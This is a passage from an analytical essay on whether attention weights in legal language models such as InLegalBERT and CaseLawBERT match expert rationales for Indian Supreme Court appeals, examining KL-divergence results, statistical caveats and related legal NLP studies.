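| CaseLawBERT | 11.2 | 82.4 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 59.7 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 8.8 | 82.8 | 64.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 60.9 |
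| CustomInLawBERT | 11.8 | 79.6 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 60.6 |

Pre-training on Indian text reduced perplexity by 26% for LegalBERT and 21% for CaseLawBERT. Perplexity comparisons between models with different vocabularies are less reliable because the models predict different units, so CustomInLawBERT's perplexity of 11.8 doesn't show that it fits Indian text worse than LegalBERT.

On the appeal task, the LegalBERT pair improved from 78.2 to 83.1, while the CaseLawBERT pair improved from 82.4 to 82.8. On 1,517 test judgments, these gains amount to very roughly 74 and six more correct predictions, respectively. InLegalBERT's lead over every other model was statistically significant. The best result in Malik and colleagues' original paper was 77.1, with the same overall design but an encoder that had no legal pre-training.

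Paul and colleagues conclude that LegalBERT is "more adaptable" to new legal text. But CaseLawBERT may have had less left to learn, because it had already been trained on millions of court decisions, whereas fewer than half of LegalBERT's documents were court decisions. This would fit Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that legal pre-training helps most when a task is difficult and resembles the pre-training text. In their hardest task, a model chose which of five legal holdings belonged with a citation in an American judgment. CaseLawBERT scored 68.0, and a BERT model trained for equally long on general text scored 62.3. On the much easier task of recognising sentences that overrule a precedent, the scores were 96.3 and 95.8.

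### Agreement with the five experts

For each of the 56 judgments in ILDC-expert, Paul and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between a model's pooling weights and each expert's distribution over the chunks. Lower values mean a closer match. This gives 280 comparisons per model, 56 for each expert. The averages include judgments whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

| Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Average |
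|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
| InLegalBERT | 44.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| *Change* | −3.0 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| CaseLawBERT | 55.2 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 50.9 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 40.7 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| *Change* | −14.5 | −8.1 | −5.0 | −6.2 | −12.9 | −9.3 |
| CustomInLawBERT | 43.7 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 44.5 |

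Paul and colleagues don't explain the scale, but the values are almost certainly multiplied by 100. The judgments in ILDC-expert average about 2,900 tokens, or 23 chunks, and uniform weights over 23 chunks cannot have a KL divergence above log 23, which is about 3.1. An unscaled average of 44.9 would require a model to give almost no weight to chunks the experts had marked heavily, so LegalBERT's average is presumably 0.449.

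If so, and if the calculation uses natural logarithms with the expert's distribution first, raising *e* to the power of a score gives the average ratio of the model's weight on a chunk to the expert's share. This is a geometric average that counts each chunk by how much the expert marked in it. The ratio is 64% for LegalBERT (*e* to the power of −0.449 is 0.64) and 65% for InLegalBERT. In the other pair, it rises from 60% for CaseLawBERT to 66% for InCaseLawBERT.

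Pre-training on Indian text therefore made little difference to LegalBERT's agreement with the experts. Agreement was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher for InLegalBERT than for LegalBERT with four experts, and slightly lower with Expert 5. CaseLawBERT's agreement rose with all five. Its largest gains were with Expert 1, who marked broadly, and Expert 5, who marked sparingly, so the improvement was not confined to one style of annotation.

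Much of the second gain reflects how badly CaseLawBERT matched the experts to begin with. Its average is 6 points higher than the worst of the other four models, whose averages lie within 3.3 points of one another. However, InCaseLawBERT has the lowest average of all five models and was the closest to four of the five experts.

Paul and colleagues note that agreement and prediction both improved with Indian text. That is true within each pair, but the sizes of the improvements don't correspond:

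| Pair | Gain in macro-F1 on appeals | Fall in average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT to InLegalBERT | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| CaseLawBERT to InCaseLawBERT | 0.4 | 9.3 |

CaseLawBERT also predicted appeal outcomes 4.2 points better than LegalBERT but matched the experts less well. Paul and colleagues note that CaseLawBERT agreed poorly with the experts, and that InCaseLawBERT matched them better than InLegalBERT despite predicting slightly worse. They point out that the agreement scores come from only 56 judgments, a small part of the test set. They report a significance test for the prediction scores but none for agreement, so it is unclear whether a difference as small as 1.3 would appear again with other judgments.

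The paper's introduction describes this result as a rising "correlation" between the models' scores and the experts', but the accurate description is that the KL divergence between them fell. Paul and colleagues report only KL divergence, not a correlation coefficient, and lower divergence doesn't imply higher correlation. In the earlier four-chunk example, Model B ranked the chunks almost exactly as the expert did but had a higher KL divergence than uniform weights, which don't rank the chunks at all.

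### What the comparison covers

All five models had been fine-tuned on Indian Supreme Court judgments before Paul and colleagues measured their attention, so even LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT had already been trained on Indian law. The experiment measures what *pre-training* on Indian text adds for models that have already been trained on foreign legal text and will later be fine-tuned on tens of thousands of Indian judgments anyway.

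The agreement table omits general-purpose BERT, although Paul and colleagues fine-tuned it for the appeal task and reported its predictions. Without it, we can't tell whether pre-training on foreign legal text had already brought attention closer to the Indian experts or moved it further away. If BERT had scored 42, legal pre-training would look almost useless for bringing attention closer to the experts, and InLegalBERT's small gain would only have recovered part of a loss. If BERT had scored 60, foreign legal text would already have brought both foreign models much closer to the experts before any training on Indian text. There is also no model that started from BERT and was pre-trained further on only Indian text, which would be the most direct test of the section's question.

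The closest test of this is to compare CustomInLawBERT, which was pre-trained entirely on Indian law, with LegalBERT, which was pre-trained on none. Their average scores are almost the same, at 44.5 and 44.9 respectively. CustomInLawBERT was closer to Experts 1 and 5, and LegalBERT was closer to the other three. This counts against the idea that Indian text is enough to produce a closer match. But CustomInLawBERT had the shortest training of the five models, and longer training might have changed its score.

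Its different vocabulary also complicates the comparison, because it moves the chunk boundaries and so changes each expert's distribution. This problem doesn't arise within the two main pairs. InLegalBERT splits text exactly as LegalBERT does, according to Paul and colleagues' *InLegalBERT* page on Hugging Face, and InCaseLawBERT keeps CaseLawBERT's vocabulary. Both models in a pair therefore divide a judgment into the same chunks and are compared with the same expert distributions, so only the attention weights differ. This makes the comparison before and after pre-training on Indian text cleaner than any comparison across the pairs, including that of InLegalBERT with InCaseLawBERT.

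Even within a pair, the models differ in training length as well as Indian text, because the later one has trained for 300,000 more steps. Zheng and colleagues controlled for extra training by continuing to pre-train BERT on Wikipedia, but Paul and colleagues have no equivalent model.

### How pre-training can change the chunk weights

Paul and colleagues add the pooling layer and the LSTM after pre-training, and both start fine-tuning untrained. Pre-training on Indian text can therefore influence the chunk weights only by changing the vectors that the encoder produces for the chunks.

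Each chunk's vector is the encoder's output for the chunk's opening marker. Pre-training affects this vector directly when the network uses it to predict whether one passage follows another, and indirectly through the gap-filling task, which changes how the encoder represents the words in the chunk. The marker's vector draws on those words through self-attention.

An invented example shows how changing the vectors can change the attention weights. It leaves out the LSTM and simplifies a chunk's score to *c* · h, where h is the chunk's vector and *c* is the scoring vector that the pooling layer learns. Suppose a judgment has one chunk of facts and one of reasoning, and *c* is (1, 5).

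| Encoder | Facts vector | Reasoning vector | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Indian text | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) | 2 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| After Indian text | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.6) | 2 and 4 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

The first encoder gives both chunks the same vector, so no choice of *c* could give them different weights. The second encoder gives facts and reasoning different vectors, perhaps because it has learned the phrases Indian judges use to introduce their conclusions. The pooling layer can then weight the two chunks differently.

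It may not favour the reasoning, however. If *c* were (1, −5), the facts would get 0.88 of the weight instead. Fine-tuning adjusts *c*, the rest of the pooling layer and the LSTM to help predict outcomes from the encoder's vectors. Two encoders can therefore lead to different pooling layers even when the design and the training judgments are identical. Paul and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.001 for the layers above the encoder and 0.00001 for its lowest layer. The new layers can thus adapt to the encoder much faster than its lowest layer changes.

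Neither stage uses the experts' markings. Pre-training can bring the attention weights closer to those markings in this way only if the encoder represents something that distinguishes the passages lawyers mark, and if that distinction helps predict the outcome. This is plausible for Indian judgments because the input includes the court's reasoning, and the experts marked text that explained their own predictions of the outcome.

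The sentence-labelling task is a rough check on the first condition. Its labels include the facts, the parties' arguments, the lower court's ruling and the reasons for the decision, so an encoder that does well can distinguish these parts of a judgment. As expected, pre-training on Indian text raised macro-F1 on 50 Indian Supreme Court judgments, by 1.7 points for LegalBERT and 0.8 points for CaseLawBERT. But CaseLawBERT's agreement with the experts increased much more than LegalBERT's, so being better at distinguishing the parts of Indian judgments is unlikely to be the whole reason for that increase.

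## What does the closer match show, and what else could produce it?

The closer match shows that pre-training on Indian text moved the pooling weights somewhat nearer to the experts' markings, by one measure, on 56 judgments. It doesn't show that the models came to rely on the experts' reasons. A general tendency to weight later passages more heavily, or to spread the weights more evenly, could also lower the KL divergence, and the smaller of the two gains may be chance. Paul and colleagues published averages rather than the weights for each judgment, so the calculations below, which don't appear in their paper, are based on their tables.

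### The end of the judgment

The input to the appeal task includes the court's reasoning, which usually comes late in a judgment. If the experts marked late passages, a model could match them simply by giving more attention weight to the end of the text.

Models of this kind do seem to favour the end of a judgment. Malik and colleagues trained models with nearly the same design, grouped the 1,517 test judgments by number of chunks and averaged the weights within each group. The last chunks received most of the weight, and earlier ones received very little. Occlusion showed a similar pattern, with the last chunk scoring highest in seven of ten published graphs. These graphs cover only judgments longer than 15 chunks of 512 tokens, which is more than twice the average length in ILDC-expert. Malik and colleagues had fine-tuned the encoder on only the last 512 tokens of each judgment, which could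 have caused the pattern. They also tested a version fine-tuned on chunks from whole judgments and got similar results.

The experts' markings are less concentrated. Hoang, Bui and Bui (2023), in *Viettel-AI at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, found only 14.8% of the marked sentences in the last 512 tokens, and covering 99% of them took about 11,000 tokens. The last 512 tokens make up about 18% of an average judgment in ILDC-expert, so the experts apparently marked the end no more densely than the rest. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different ways of counting tokens. It still counts against the simplest version of the objection, since a model with nearly all its weight on the last page or so would match these experts badly.

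Paul and colleagues' scores also suggest that their models probably put less weight on the end of the judgments than Malik and colleagues' models did. If LegalBERT's average divergence of 44.9 stands for 0.449, as the length of the judgments suggests, the model can't have put much more than 60% of its weight on the last 512 tokens on average. A larger share would have left too little for the 85% of marked sentences that come earlier, which would have raised the divergence.

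A milder preference for late passages could still explain part of the match. The experts may have marked more in the second half of a judgment than in the first, without favouring the last page, and a model whose weights rose gradually from start to finish would then score well. Hoang and colleagues' figures don't rule this out.

They do show that what helps a model predict differs from what lawyers mark. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on either the start or the end of each judgment. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that was pre-trained differently, and Longformer is an encoder that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives macro-F1 on ILDC.

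| Encoder | Tokens used | Start of judgment | End of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | 512 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 512 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Paul and colleagues' LegalBERT model scored 0.78 when given up to 16,384 tokens of each judgment. LegalBERT alone came within about four points of that using only the last 512 tokens, which contain about a seventh of the marked sentences. A model can therefore predict fairly well without most of the text the experts considered important. If a model relied mainly on the end of the judgment, a heatmap that showed this faithfully would match the experts' markings less well than a misleading one that spread its highlights throughout.

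### More even weights

KL divergence also penalises weights that are too concentrated. Model B in the earlier four-chunk example has weights of (0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.95), which favour the right chunk too strongly for an expert whose distribution is (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Suppose another model has the same weights in reverse order, so that it favours the one chunk the expert left blank. Halving the scores that enter the softmax makes the weights more even without changing how the chunks rank. The table gives the KL divergence from the expert.

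| Model | Original scores | Scores halved | All scores equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right chunk | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Favours the wrong chunk | 3.60 | 1.65 | 0.49 |

Halving the scores greatly improves both results, although neither model is any better at finding the important chunk. The second model still puts 72% of its weight on the blank chunk, and its result would improve further if it weighted every chunk equally.

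Further pre-training could easily have such an effect. If an encoder produces more similar vectors for the chunks of a judgment, the pooling layer will tend to weight them more evenly. The length of fine-tuning could matter too. Paul and colleagues allowed up to 25 passes through the training data but stopped early when appropriate, so some encoders may have been fine-tuned for longer than others.

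This matters most for CaseLawBERT, which started with by far the worst match. It may have given weight to the wrong passages, or too much weight to reasonable ones. Paul and colleagues don't report the entropy of the weights, which would measure how even they are, or a rank-based score, which would ignore evenness. Either would help to show whether the weights shifted to better passages or only changed in evenness.

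### What uniform attention would score

Nobody knows whether any of the five models matched the experts better than uniform attention would have. If an expert spreads the marks equally over a share *f* of the chunks, uniform attention scores −log *f*. When the expert marks about 64% of the chunks, this score is 0.45, the same as LegalBERT's presumed average.

In a judgment of 23 chunks, 64% is about 15 chunks, and an expert could reach that number by marking only one sentence in each. Malik and colleagues observe that the experts ranked only a small set of sentences in each judgment, but the KL calculation depends on how those sentences are spread over the chunks.

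Suppose the experts had marked two thirds of the chunks equally, and each model had spread its weight evenly within the marked chunks. The scores would then mean that CaseLawBERT put 60% of its weight on marked chunks and InCaseLawBERT put 66% there. Uniform attention would put 67% there, so the whole improvement could come from the model losing a mild bias toward unmarked chunks. If the experts had instead marked only three of 23 chunks, uniform attention would score about 2.04, and all five models would match the experts far better than uniform attention would.

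Some indirect evidence favours the models. Experts 2 and 5 marked sparingly, and if they marked fewer chunks than the other experts, uniform attention should match them less well. For instance, if Expert 2 had marked half as many chunks as Expert 4, with equal marks in each, uniform attention would score 0.69 worse against Expert 2 than against Expert 4. The five models' average is only about 0.025 worse. Either the sparing experts marked passages in nearly as many chunks as the others, or the models put extra weight on the passages that even a sparing expert would mark. The second would be impressive for models that never saw the markings, but the first seems more likely. The published averages aren't enough to tell which is right. The markings themselves would be, and the calculation would require no training.

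### Fifty-six judgments

The paper reports no significance test for the agreement scores, and each model's average covers 280 comparisons but only 56 judgments. The five comparisons for each judgment are not independent, because they use the same attention weights and the experts often marked the same passages. CaseLawBERT's agreement improved with all five experts and LegalBERT's with four, but this is weaker evidence than the same improvements would be if the comparisons were independent.

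The more the difference varies between judgments, the larger it has to be to count as a real effect. For each judgment, one could average the KL divergence over the five experts for each model, then subtract the later model's average from the earlier one's. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these 56 differences divided by √56 (about 7.5). The mean should be at least about two standard errors from zero before anyone treats it as real.

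| Pair | Mean difference | Largest standard deviation at which it is two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT to InLegalBERT | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| CaseLawBERT to InCaseLawBERT | 0.093 | 0.35 |

The average divergence is around 0.45, so the change from one encoder to another probably varies by more than 0.05 between judgments. LegalBERT's gain is therefore probably indistinguishable from noise. CaseLawBERT's gain could well be larger than the noise, but confirming this would require the individual scores.

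A significance test on these 56 judgments would not account for variation between training runs. Paul and colleagues report no repeated runs for the agreement scores, although Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown that attention weights can depend on the random starting values. Malik and colleagues noticed that some of their models' prediction scores varied, and gave a mean and variance for those scores. If CaseLawBERT's run produced unusually poor weights, almost any later model would look like an improvement.

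Other legal researchers have reported the uncertainty of such scores. Santosh and colleagues, who compare models with expert rationales for European human rights cases, give a standard error for each agreement score and use a paired t-test to compare two of their models. *Vichara* uses a larger sample of Indian cases, the test portion of the PredEx dataset, which has 3,044 appellate cases with expert explanations. With that many cases, the standard error would be about a seventh of what it is with 56, if the explanations can be converted into the same kind of distribution.

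The pre-training corpus may also have included the test cases. It overlaps with ILDC in court and period, so unless Paul and colleagues removed the 56 judgments, it probably contains many of them, along with their final decisions. It is unclear whether this would affect the attention weights, but it is another way Indian text could help without teaching the models anything general about Indian law. Testing on judgments issued after the corpus was compiled would avoid the problem.

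### Accuracy and agreement

As the previous section showed, the model that gained more in agreement gained less in prediction. One would expect the reverse if a better grasp of Indian law had produced both gains.

The five models together show no clear relationship either. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the points, is almost exactly 0 between macro-F1 and KL divergence. The Spearman correlation between macro-F1 and closeness to the experts is 0.6, but five models in random order would reach 0.6 or more about 17% of the time. Leaving out CaseLawBERT changes the Pearson correlation to −0.80, which would suggest that better predictors match the experts more closely. Because the result depends so heavily on one model, it does not support a conclusion in either direction, especially as KL scores are not strictly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

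If accuracy is only weakly related to agreement with lawyers, a developer can't assume that the most accurate model has the heatmap that best matches lawyers' views, or the reverse. The weak relationship wouldn't prove that the attention weights are unfaithful, though. A model can become more accurate by learning a shortcut that lawyers would never use, and a faithful heatmap would then match their views less well.

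### From matching passages to matching reasons

Even if every statistical objection failed, the markings would explain only the experts' own predictions. Nobody asked the experts how a model made its predictions, and they had no way of knowing.

A match implies shared reasoning only if the highly weighted passages determined the model's prediction and the model used them for the same reason as the expert. KL divergence provides no evidence that either condition holds.

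The following invented examples show why the first assumption needs its own test. In each, a model correctly predicts that the court accepted an appeal. "Leave granted" is a standard phrase meaning that the court has given permission to appeal. In these examples, it happened to be more common in successful appeals in the training data.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The heatmap highlights the court's finding that the High Court lacked jurisdiction. The model relied on that finding. | The heatmap highlights the finding on jurisdiction, but the model relied on "leave granted". |
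| **Implausible** | The heatmap highlights "leave granted", and the model relied on it. | The heatmap highlights a list of hearing dates, but the model relied on "leave granted". |

An expert who marked the finding on jurisdiction would agree with both heatmaps in the upper row, and the two could have the same KL divergence. Only an experiment on the model could tell them apart. The lower left heatmap would get a poor agreement score even though it is the most useful to a developer, because it shows the shortcut.

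The second assumption can fail even in the upper left case. The finding on jurisdiction might contain the words "we are unable to sustain the order". The expert used the passage because a court without jurisdiction cannot make a valid order, but the model might rely on it because it has learned that such words usually precede a successful appeal. The words would then affect its prediction in the same way if the court had used them about an unrelated point. The risk is particularly relevant to the Indian judgments, because many phrases in the court's reasoning come close to announcing the result.

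A model's attention can closely match the experts' choices even when its prediction is wrong. If InLegalBERT was as accurate on ILDC-expert as on the full test set, it got nine or ten of the 56 outcomes wrong. The experts were usually right, so in most of these cases a close match means that the model gave high attention weight to passages that the experts used to justify the opposite outcome. Such a match still raises Paul and colleagues' average.

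Pooling weights can't reveal this conflict because they are always positive, whichever outcome a passage favours. More detailed annotations would help to detect it. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), legal experts labelled sentences as supporting or opposing the outcome. They also labelled parts of sentences, because a single sentence can contain points on both sides. A researcher could compare such labels with positive and negative scores from another method, but not with attention weights alone.

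### Uses of an agreement score

Checking agreement with experts can still reveal problems. If a model puts most of its weight on page numbers, lists of counsel or procedural dates, either the model relies on irrelevant text or its heatmap does not accurately show what it relies on. Either problem is a reason to examine the model more closely and not to show the heatmap to a judge as an explanation. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the model and heatmap are sound, because a model could rely on a shortcut while putting its weight on passages that experts consider relevant.

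If a lawyer only wants help finding the important parts of a long judgment, the highlights don't have to explain the prediction, and agreement with experts is close to what the lawyer needs. But the lawyer would probably care more about whether the top few passages are relevant than about KL divergence over the whole judgment. The tool should also be more useful than turning straight to the discussion section.

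Neither use requires claiming that a model reasons like a lawyer. Malik and colleagues, who used occlusion in their own comparison, concluded that the algorithm and the experts had significantly different points of view.

### Tests on the same models

Researchers could answer most of these questions with the existing encoders, which Paul and colleagues have made public, but they would need to fine-tune them again for the appeal task. At about 30 hours per run, five runs for each of the six models (the five legal encoders and general-purpose BERT) would take 900 hours, or a little over five weeks.

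1. *Baselines.* Score uniform attention and a position-only profile against each expert, using the same chunks as for the model. The improvement after Indian pre-training would be more interesting if the later models clearly beat both.

2. *Sharpness.* Report the entropy of each model's weights. Then multiply each model's softmax scores by a constant, chosen on half of the judgments to give the best match, and compare the models on the other half. If InCaseLawBERT's advantage disappears, its weights had become more even without becoming better aimed. A rank-based measure would provide a second check.

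3. *Noise.* Repeat fine-tuning from different random starting values, and compare the models within each pair judgment by judgment. Any significance test should treat the judgment as the unit, since the five experts' scores for one judgment are not independent.

4. *Input without the court's reasoning.* Fine-tune and test the models on a version that omits it. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* used a classifier that labels sentences by function to extract the facts and other information, such as statutes and precedents. The comparison should then include only those expert markings that remain in the input. The Swiss experts marked only the facts section, so their annotations already suit a test of this kind. A match that survived would be harder to explain by late passages or by phrases that announce the result.

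5. *Need for attention.* Train the model again with uniform pooling weights, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test. Malik and colleagues found that adding attention to a recurrent layer brought no significant improvement in prediction, so Paul and colleagues' models may not need the learned weights either.

6. *Deletion.* Remove the highest-weighted chunks from the text, and compare the effect with that of removing equally many random chunks from similar positions, a comparison that Pawar and colleagues did not report for their statute model. Removing the passages that the experts marked would be just as informative. If Indian pre-training really brought the models closer to the experts' reasons, removing those passages should affect InCaseLawBERT more than CaseLawBERT, compared with removing similar unmarked passages.

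7. *Editing.* Change the legal content of a marked passage while keeping its typical phrases, for example by making the court find that the High Court did have jurisdiction. In other copies, keep the content but rephrase it. A lawyer would have to confirm that each edit had the intended legal effect. A model that used the passage as the experts did should respond to the change of content and largely ignore the change of wording.

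## How has attention fared in other legal studies?

Other legal studies have found little support for attention weights as explanations, but most tested the weights only lightly. Researchers have judged heatmaps by eye, scored highlighted text against experts' markings, deleted highlighted sentences, and measured whether highlights help people decide cases. These tests measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't make up for a poor result on another.

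### A heatmap of a human rights case

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) describes several models trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models predict from the facts of a case whether the court found any violation. One is a slightly modified version of Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network, with one attention layer that weights the words of each fact and another that weights the facts.

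Chalkidis and colleagues published this network's heatmap for a single case, in which the court found a violation of the ban on torture and degrading treatment. The network gave high weights to facts 2 to 4, which report that police officers beat the applicant for several hours and that an examination found concussion. The words "concussion", "bruises" and "damaged" stood out. The network also gave a high weight to the first fact, which seemed irrelevant. It highlighted the city of Kharkiv, its district police station and its prosecutor's office, which the researchers considered a possible sign of bias.

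In a follow-up experiment, they used a program to replace the names it recognised with general tags, so that "Kharkiv" became "location", and retrained the models on the masked text. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original text | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer over all words | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| Hierarchical attention network | 80.5 | 80.2 |
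| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 |

The network with the suspicious heatmap did almost as well without names, so it doesn't need them. The original version may still have used them, because a retrained model can learn to rely on something else. Removing names lowered Hierarchical BERT's score the most, by about two points. The heatmap was useful because it led to an experiment, but it could not have shown how much the names mattered.

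One heatmap is very weak evidence about attention. Anyone who knows that the court found ill-treatment will notice "concussion" and may overlook the irrelevant first fact. Chalkidis and colleagues report no assessment by a lawyer, and they caution that attention scores give some indication of what affects a prediction but are "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust".

### Topics are easier than outcomes

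In the doctoral thesis *Deep Neural Networks for Information Mining from Legal Texts*, Chalkidis (2021) was more critical of the same heatmaps. Highlighted words give lawyers little practical help because the documents are long and the task is complex. Highlighted paragraphs would suit them better, but the models often gave high weights to paragraphs that were trivial or contained only demographic information. Chalkidis concluded that the models' reasoning was "far from human reasoning" and turned to models that select paragraphs as part of making a prediction.

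Heatmaps looked better on another task in the thesis, labeling EU laws by subject. A law can have several labels, and Chalkidis compared a model that has one set of attention weights for all labels with a model that has a separate set for each label. An invented criminal case shows the difference.

| Sentence | One set for all labels | Set for "theft" | Set for "assault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He entered the house at night. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
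| He took the jewellery. | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| He hit the owner. | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The single set of weights shows that two sentences have high weights, but not which label each sentence supports. In the thesis, the separate sets also concentrated on fewer, more specific words, while the single set spread its weight over many words, some of them irrelevant. Chalkidis suggests that a separate set depends less on vectors that contain information from other words. This hypothesis is based on heatmaps of two laws, and the thesis lacked the resources for a formal human evaluation.

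The difference between the tasks makes sense. A few words often reveal the subject of a law, much as a few words in a discharge summary were almost enough to identify diabetes in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Whether police conduct violated the Convention depends on how several facts combine and on earlier case law, which the model doesn't see. A person who approves suggested subject labels could check a highlighted word at a glance, but a judge could not check a predicted violation that way, even though the need for an explanation is much greater.

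### Too little text, or too much

Malik and colleagues also tried using attention to explain predictions on the Indian appeal task, but dropped it because it picked out only a few tokens or short phrases. They found that none of the existing explanation methods suited their setting, so they developed one based on occlusion.

They object to the form of the explanation. The five experts had marked whole sentences, and a few scattered words cannot match a sentence well even if they all come from it. The pooling weights in the same kind of model are too coarse, because each covers a whole chunk of text. Malik and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens, which could contain a dozen or more sentences. Lawyers mark sentences or passages, which fall between these two sizes, and neither kind of attention weights them directly. A developer has to add a rule that converts the weights to those units, so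 any comparison with experts tests the rule as well as the weights.

### The SemEval competition

*SemEval 2023 Task 6* (Modi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2023) describes three tasks on Indian legal documents from SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. One task asked teams to predict the outcomes of appeals and to extract the sentences that explained each prediction. The organisers compared the extracts with legal experts' annotations using ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words two texts share.

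Rusnachenko, Markchom and Liang (2023), in *nclu_team at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, used two methods to derive explanations from attention weights. The method for BERT-type encoders used the self-attention weights between each token and the marker at the start of the input, taken only from the last head of the top layer. They selected the three tokens with the highest weights and extracted a window of 128 tokens around each.

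Their other model was a convolutional network, which combines each word with its close neighbours, followed by a single attention layer over the words. They ranked sentences by the average attention weight of their words, then took the highest-weighted stretch of up to 100 words from each until the explanation reached 320 words.

They also tried different ways of preparing the text. One removed sentences that occurred in judgments with both outcomes. Another reversed the order of the sentences, so the network read the end of a judgment first. A third also dropped sentences whose verbs favoured neither outcome. The scores are in percent.

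| Model | Preparation of the text | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Shared sentences removed | 4.50 | 18.10 |
| Convolutional | Also reversed | 4.60 | 17.35 |
| Convolutional | Also without neutral sentences | 4.65 | 18.31 |
| RoBERTa | None | 4.52 | 19.14 |
| RoBERTa | Shared sentences removed | 4.54 | 19.04 |
| LegalBERT | Shared sentences removed | 4.15 | 18.39 |

The score of 4.65 placed third among 11 teams, whose scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.73. One team's variants therefore covered most of the competition's range. The ranking of these variants also depends on the measure, since RoBERTa scores higher than every convolutional version on ROUGE-L. With only 50 judgments in the test set, such small differences may well be due to chance.

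The encoders' scores depend very little on attention. RoBERTa and LegalBERT read only the last 510 tokens of each judgment, and three separate windows of 128 tokens cover three quarters of those, so almost any three well-spaced tokens would have produced much the same extract. Using the last head is also arbitrary, because the heads in a layer have no meaningful order.

Reading only the end of each judgment should have seriously hurt RoBERTa's score, because most of the experts' markings in ILDC-expert, the probable source of the competition's 50 judgments, come earlier. The convolutional network accepted up to 4,000 words, enough for an average judgment of about 2,300 words, yet it scored about the same as RoBERTa. Either its attention made poor use of the extra text, or ROUGE-2 scores this low barely reflect which part of a judgment an extract comes from.

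The scores are strangely low for extracts from the same document. If the experts had marked a tenth of a 2,315-word judgment, the average length in the test set, a random 320-word extract would contain about 32 marked words. About 10% of the extract's word pairs would be in the marked text, about 14% of the marked pairs would be in the extract, and the usual combined score would be about 12%. Every team scored less than half of that. A score of 4.65% would be the chance level only if the experts had marked about 3% of each judgment, or about 65 words.

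The experts' annotations may have been that short, or the scoring may have differed from a plain comparison of two extracts. Rusnachenko and colleagues give no score for random passages, so we can't tell whether attention did better than chance. The competition is therefore not evidence for or against attention as a guide to what experts mark.

Its rankings do show that predicting outcomes and extracting explanations are separate skills. *Nonet at SemEval-2023 Task 6* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that came first for explanation but 11th for prediction. Paul and colleagues' models had shown a similar mismatch.

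### One attention mechanism per statute

Pawar and colleagues designed a model in which attention should be easier to interpret. It predicts which statutes are relevant to a case from a description of the facts. Each statute has its own attention weights, as in Chalkidis's model for EU laws, but here the weights also depend on the statute's wording.

The Sentence-BERT encoder first turns each sentence of the case and the text of each statute into vectors. The model then computes weights with the same formula as self-attention, except that the query comes from the statute and the keys from the sentences. Sentences that match the statute in the way the model has learned get high weights, and the model uses these weights to average the sentence vectors. Three heads do this in parallel for each statute, with separate matrices, and further layers turn their combined output into a yes or no for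 that statute. The explanation is the top-weighted sentence from each head, or one to three sentences in total, because the same sentence can rank first in more than one head.

The wording of the statute seems to help the model predict outcomes. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the statute vectors with random ones, macro-F1 fell from 0.355 to 0.322 for Indian cases and from 0.763 to 0.692 for European ones. The published explanations also look sensible. For example, for the ban on discrimination, the model highlighted an applicant's allegation that officers had repeatedly referred to his Roma origin.

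Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence separately, and no recurrent layer mixes the sentences afterwards, so a weight on sentence 12 applies to that sentence alone. This design avoids the problem that caused the most trouble in the 2019 experiments. In this model, deleting a sentence from the text does not change the other sentences' vectors, so it has the same effect as removing the sentence at the attention layer, the method Serrano and Smith used.

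Pawar and colleagues also masked every number in the case descriptions, because many descriptions cited the statute the model had to predict, for example by mentioning an offence "under Sections 498A, 506B, 324". Without this step, a heatmap might have highlighted the section number instead of the facts that made the section relevant.

### What the deletion test can show

In the deletion test described earlier, the model dropped 43.0% of its 59,087 predictions for Indian cases and 12.2% of its 1,657 predictions for European ones. More than half of all the Indian predictions were wrong.

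The Indian result would be easier to interpret if it were broken down by case length. The test removes at most three sentences, so the result seems impressive for an average case, which has 57. Case lengths vary enormously, though, and three sentences may be most of a short case.

The test also records only whether a prediction changes from yes to no. A prediction that was barely a yes can change after losing much less evidence than it may take to change a confident one. The model was much less accurate on the Indian cases, where it chose among 100 sections of the penal code, than on the European ones, where it chose among ten articles. Lower confidence on the Indian cases, if the model had it, could explain part of the gap between the two figures, and so could the repetition in the European descriptions. Measuring the change in probability would help separate the two explanations.

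### Explanations from a language model

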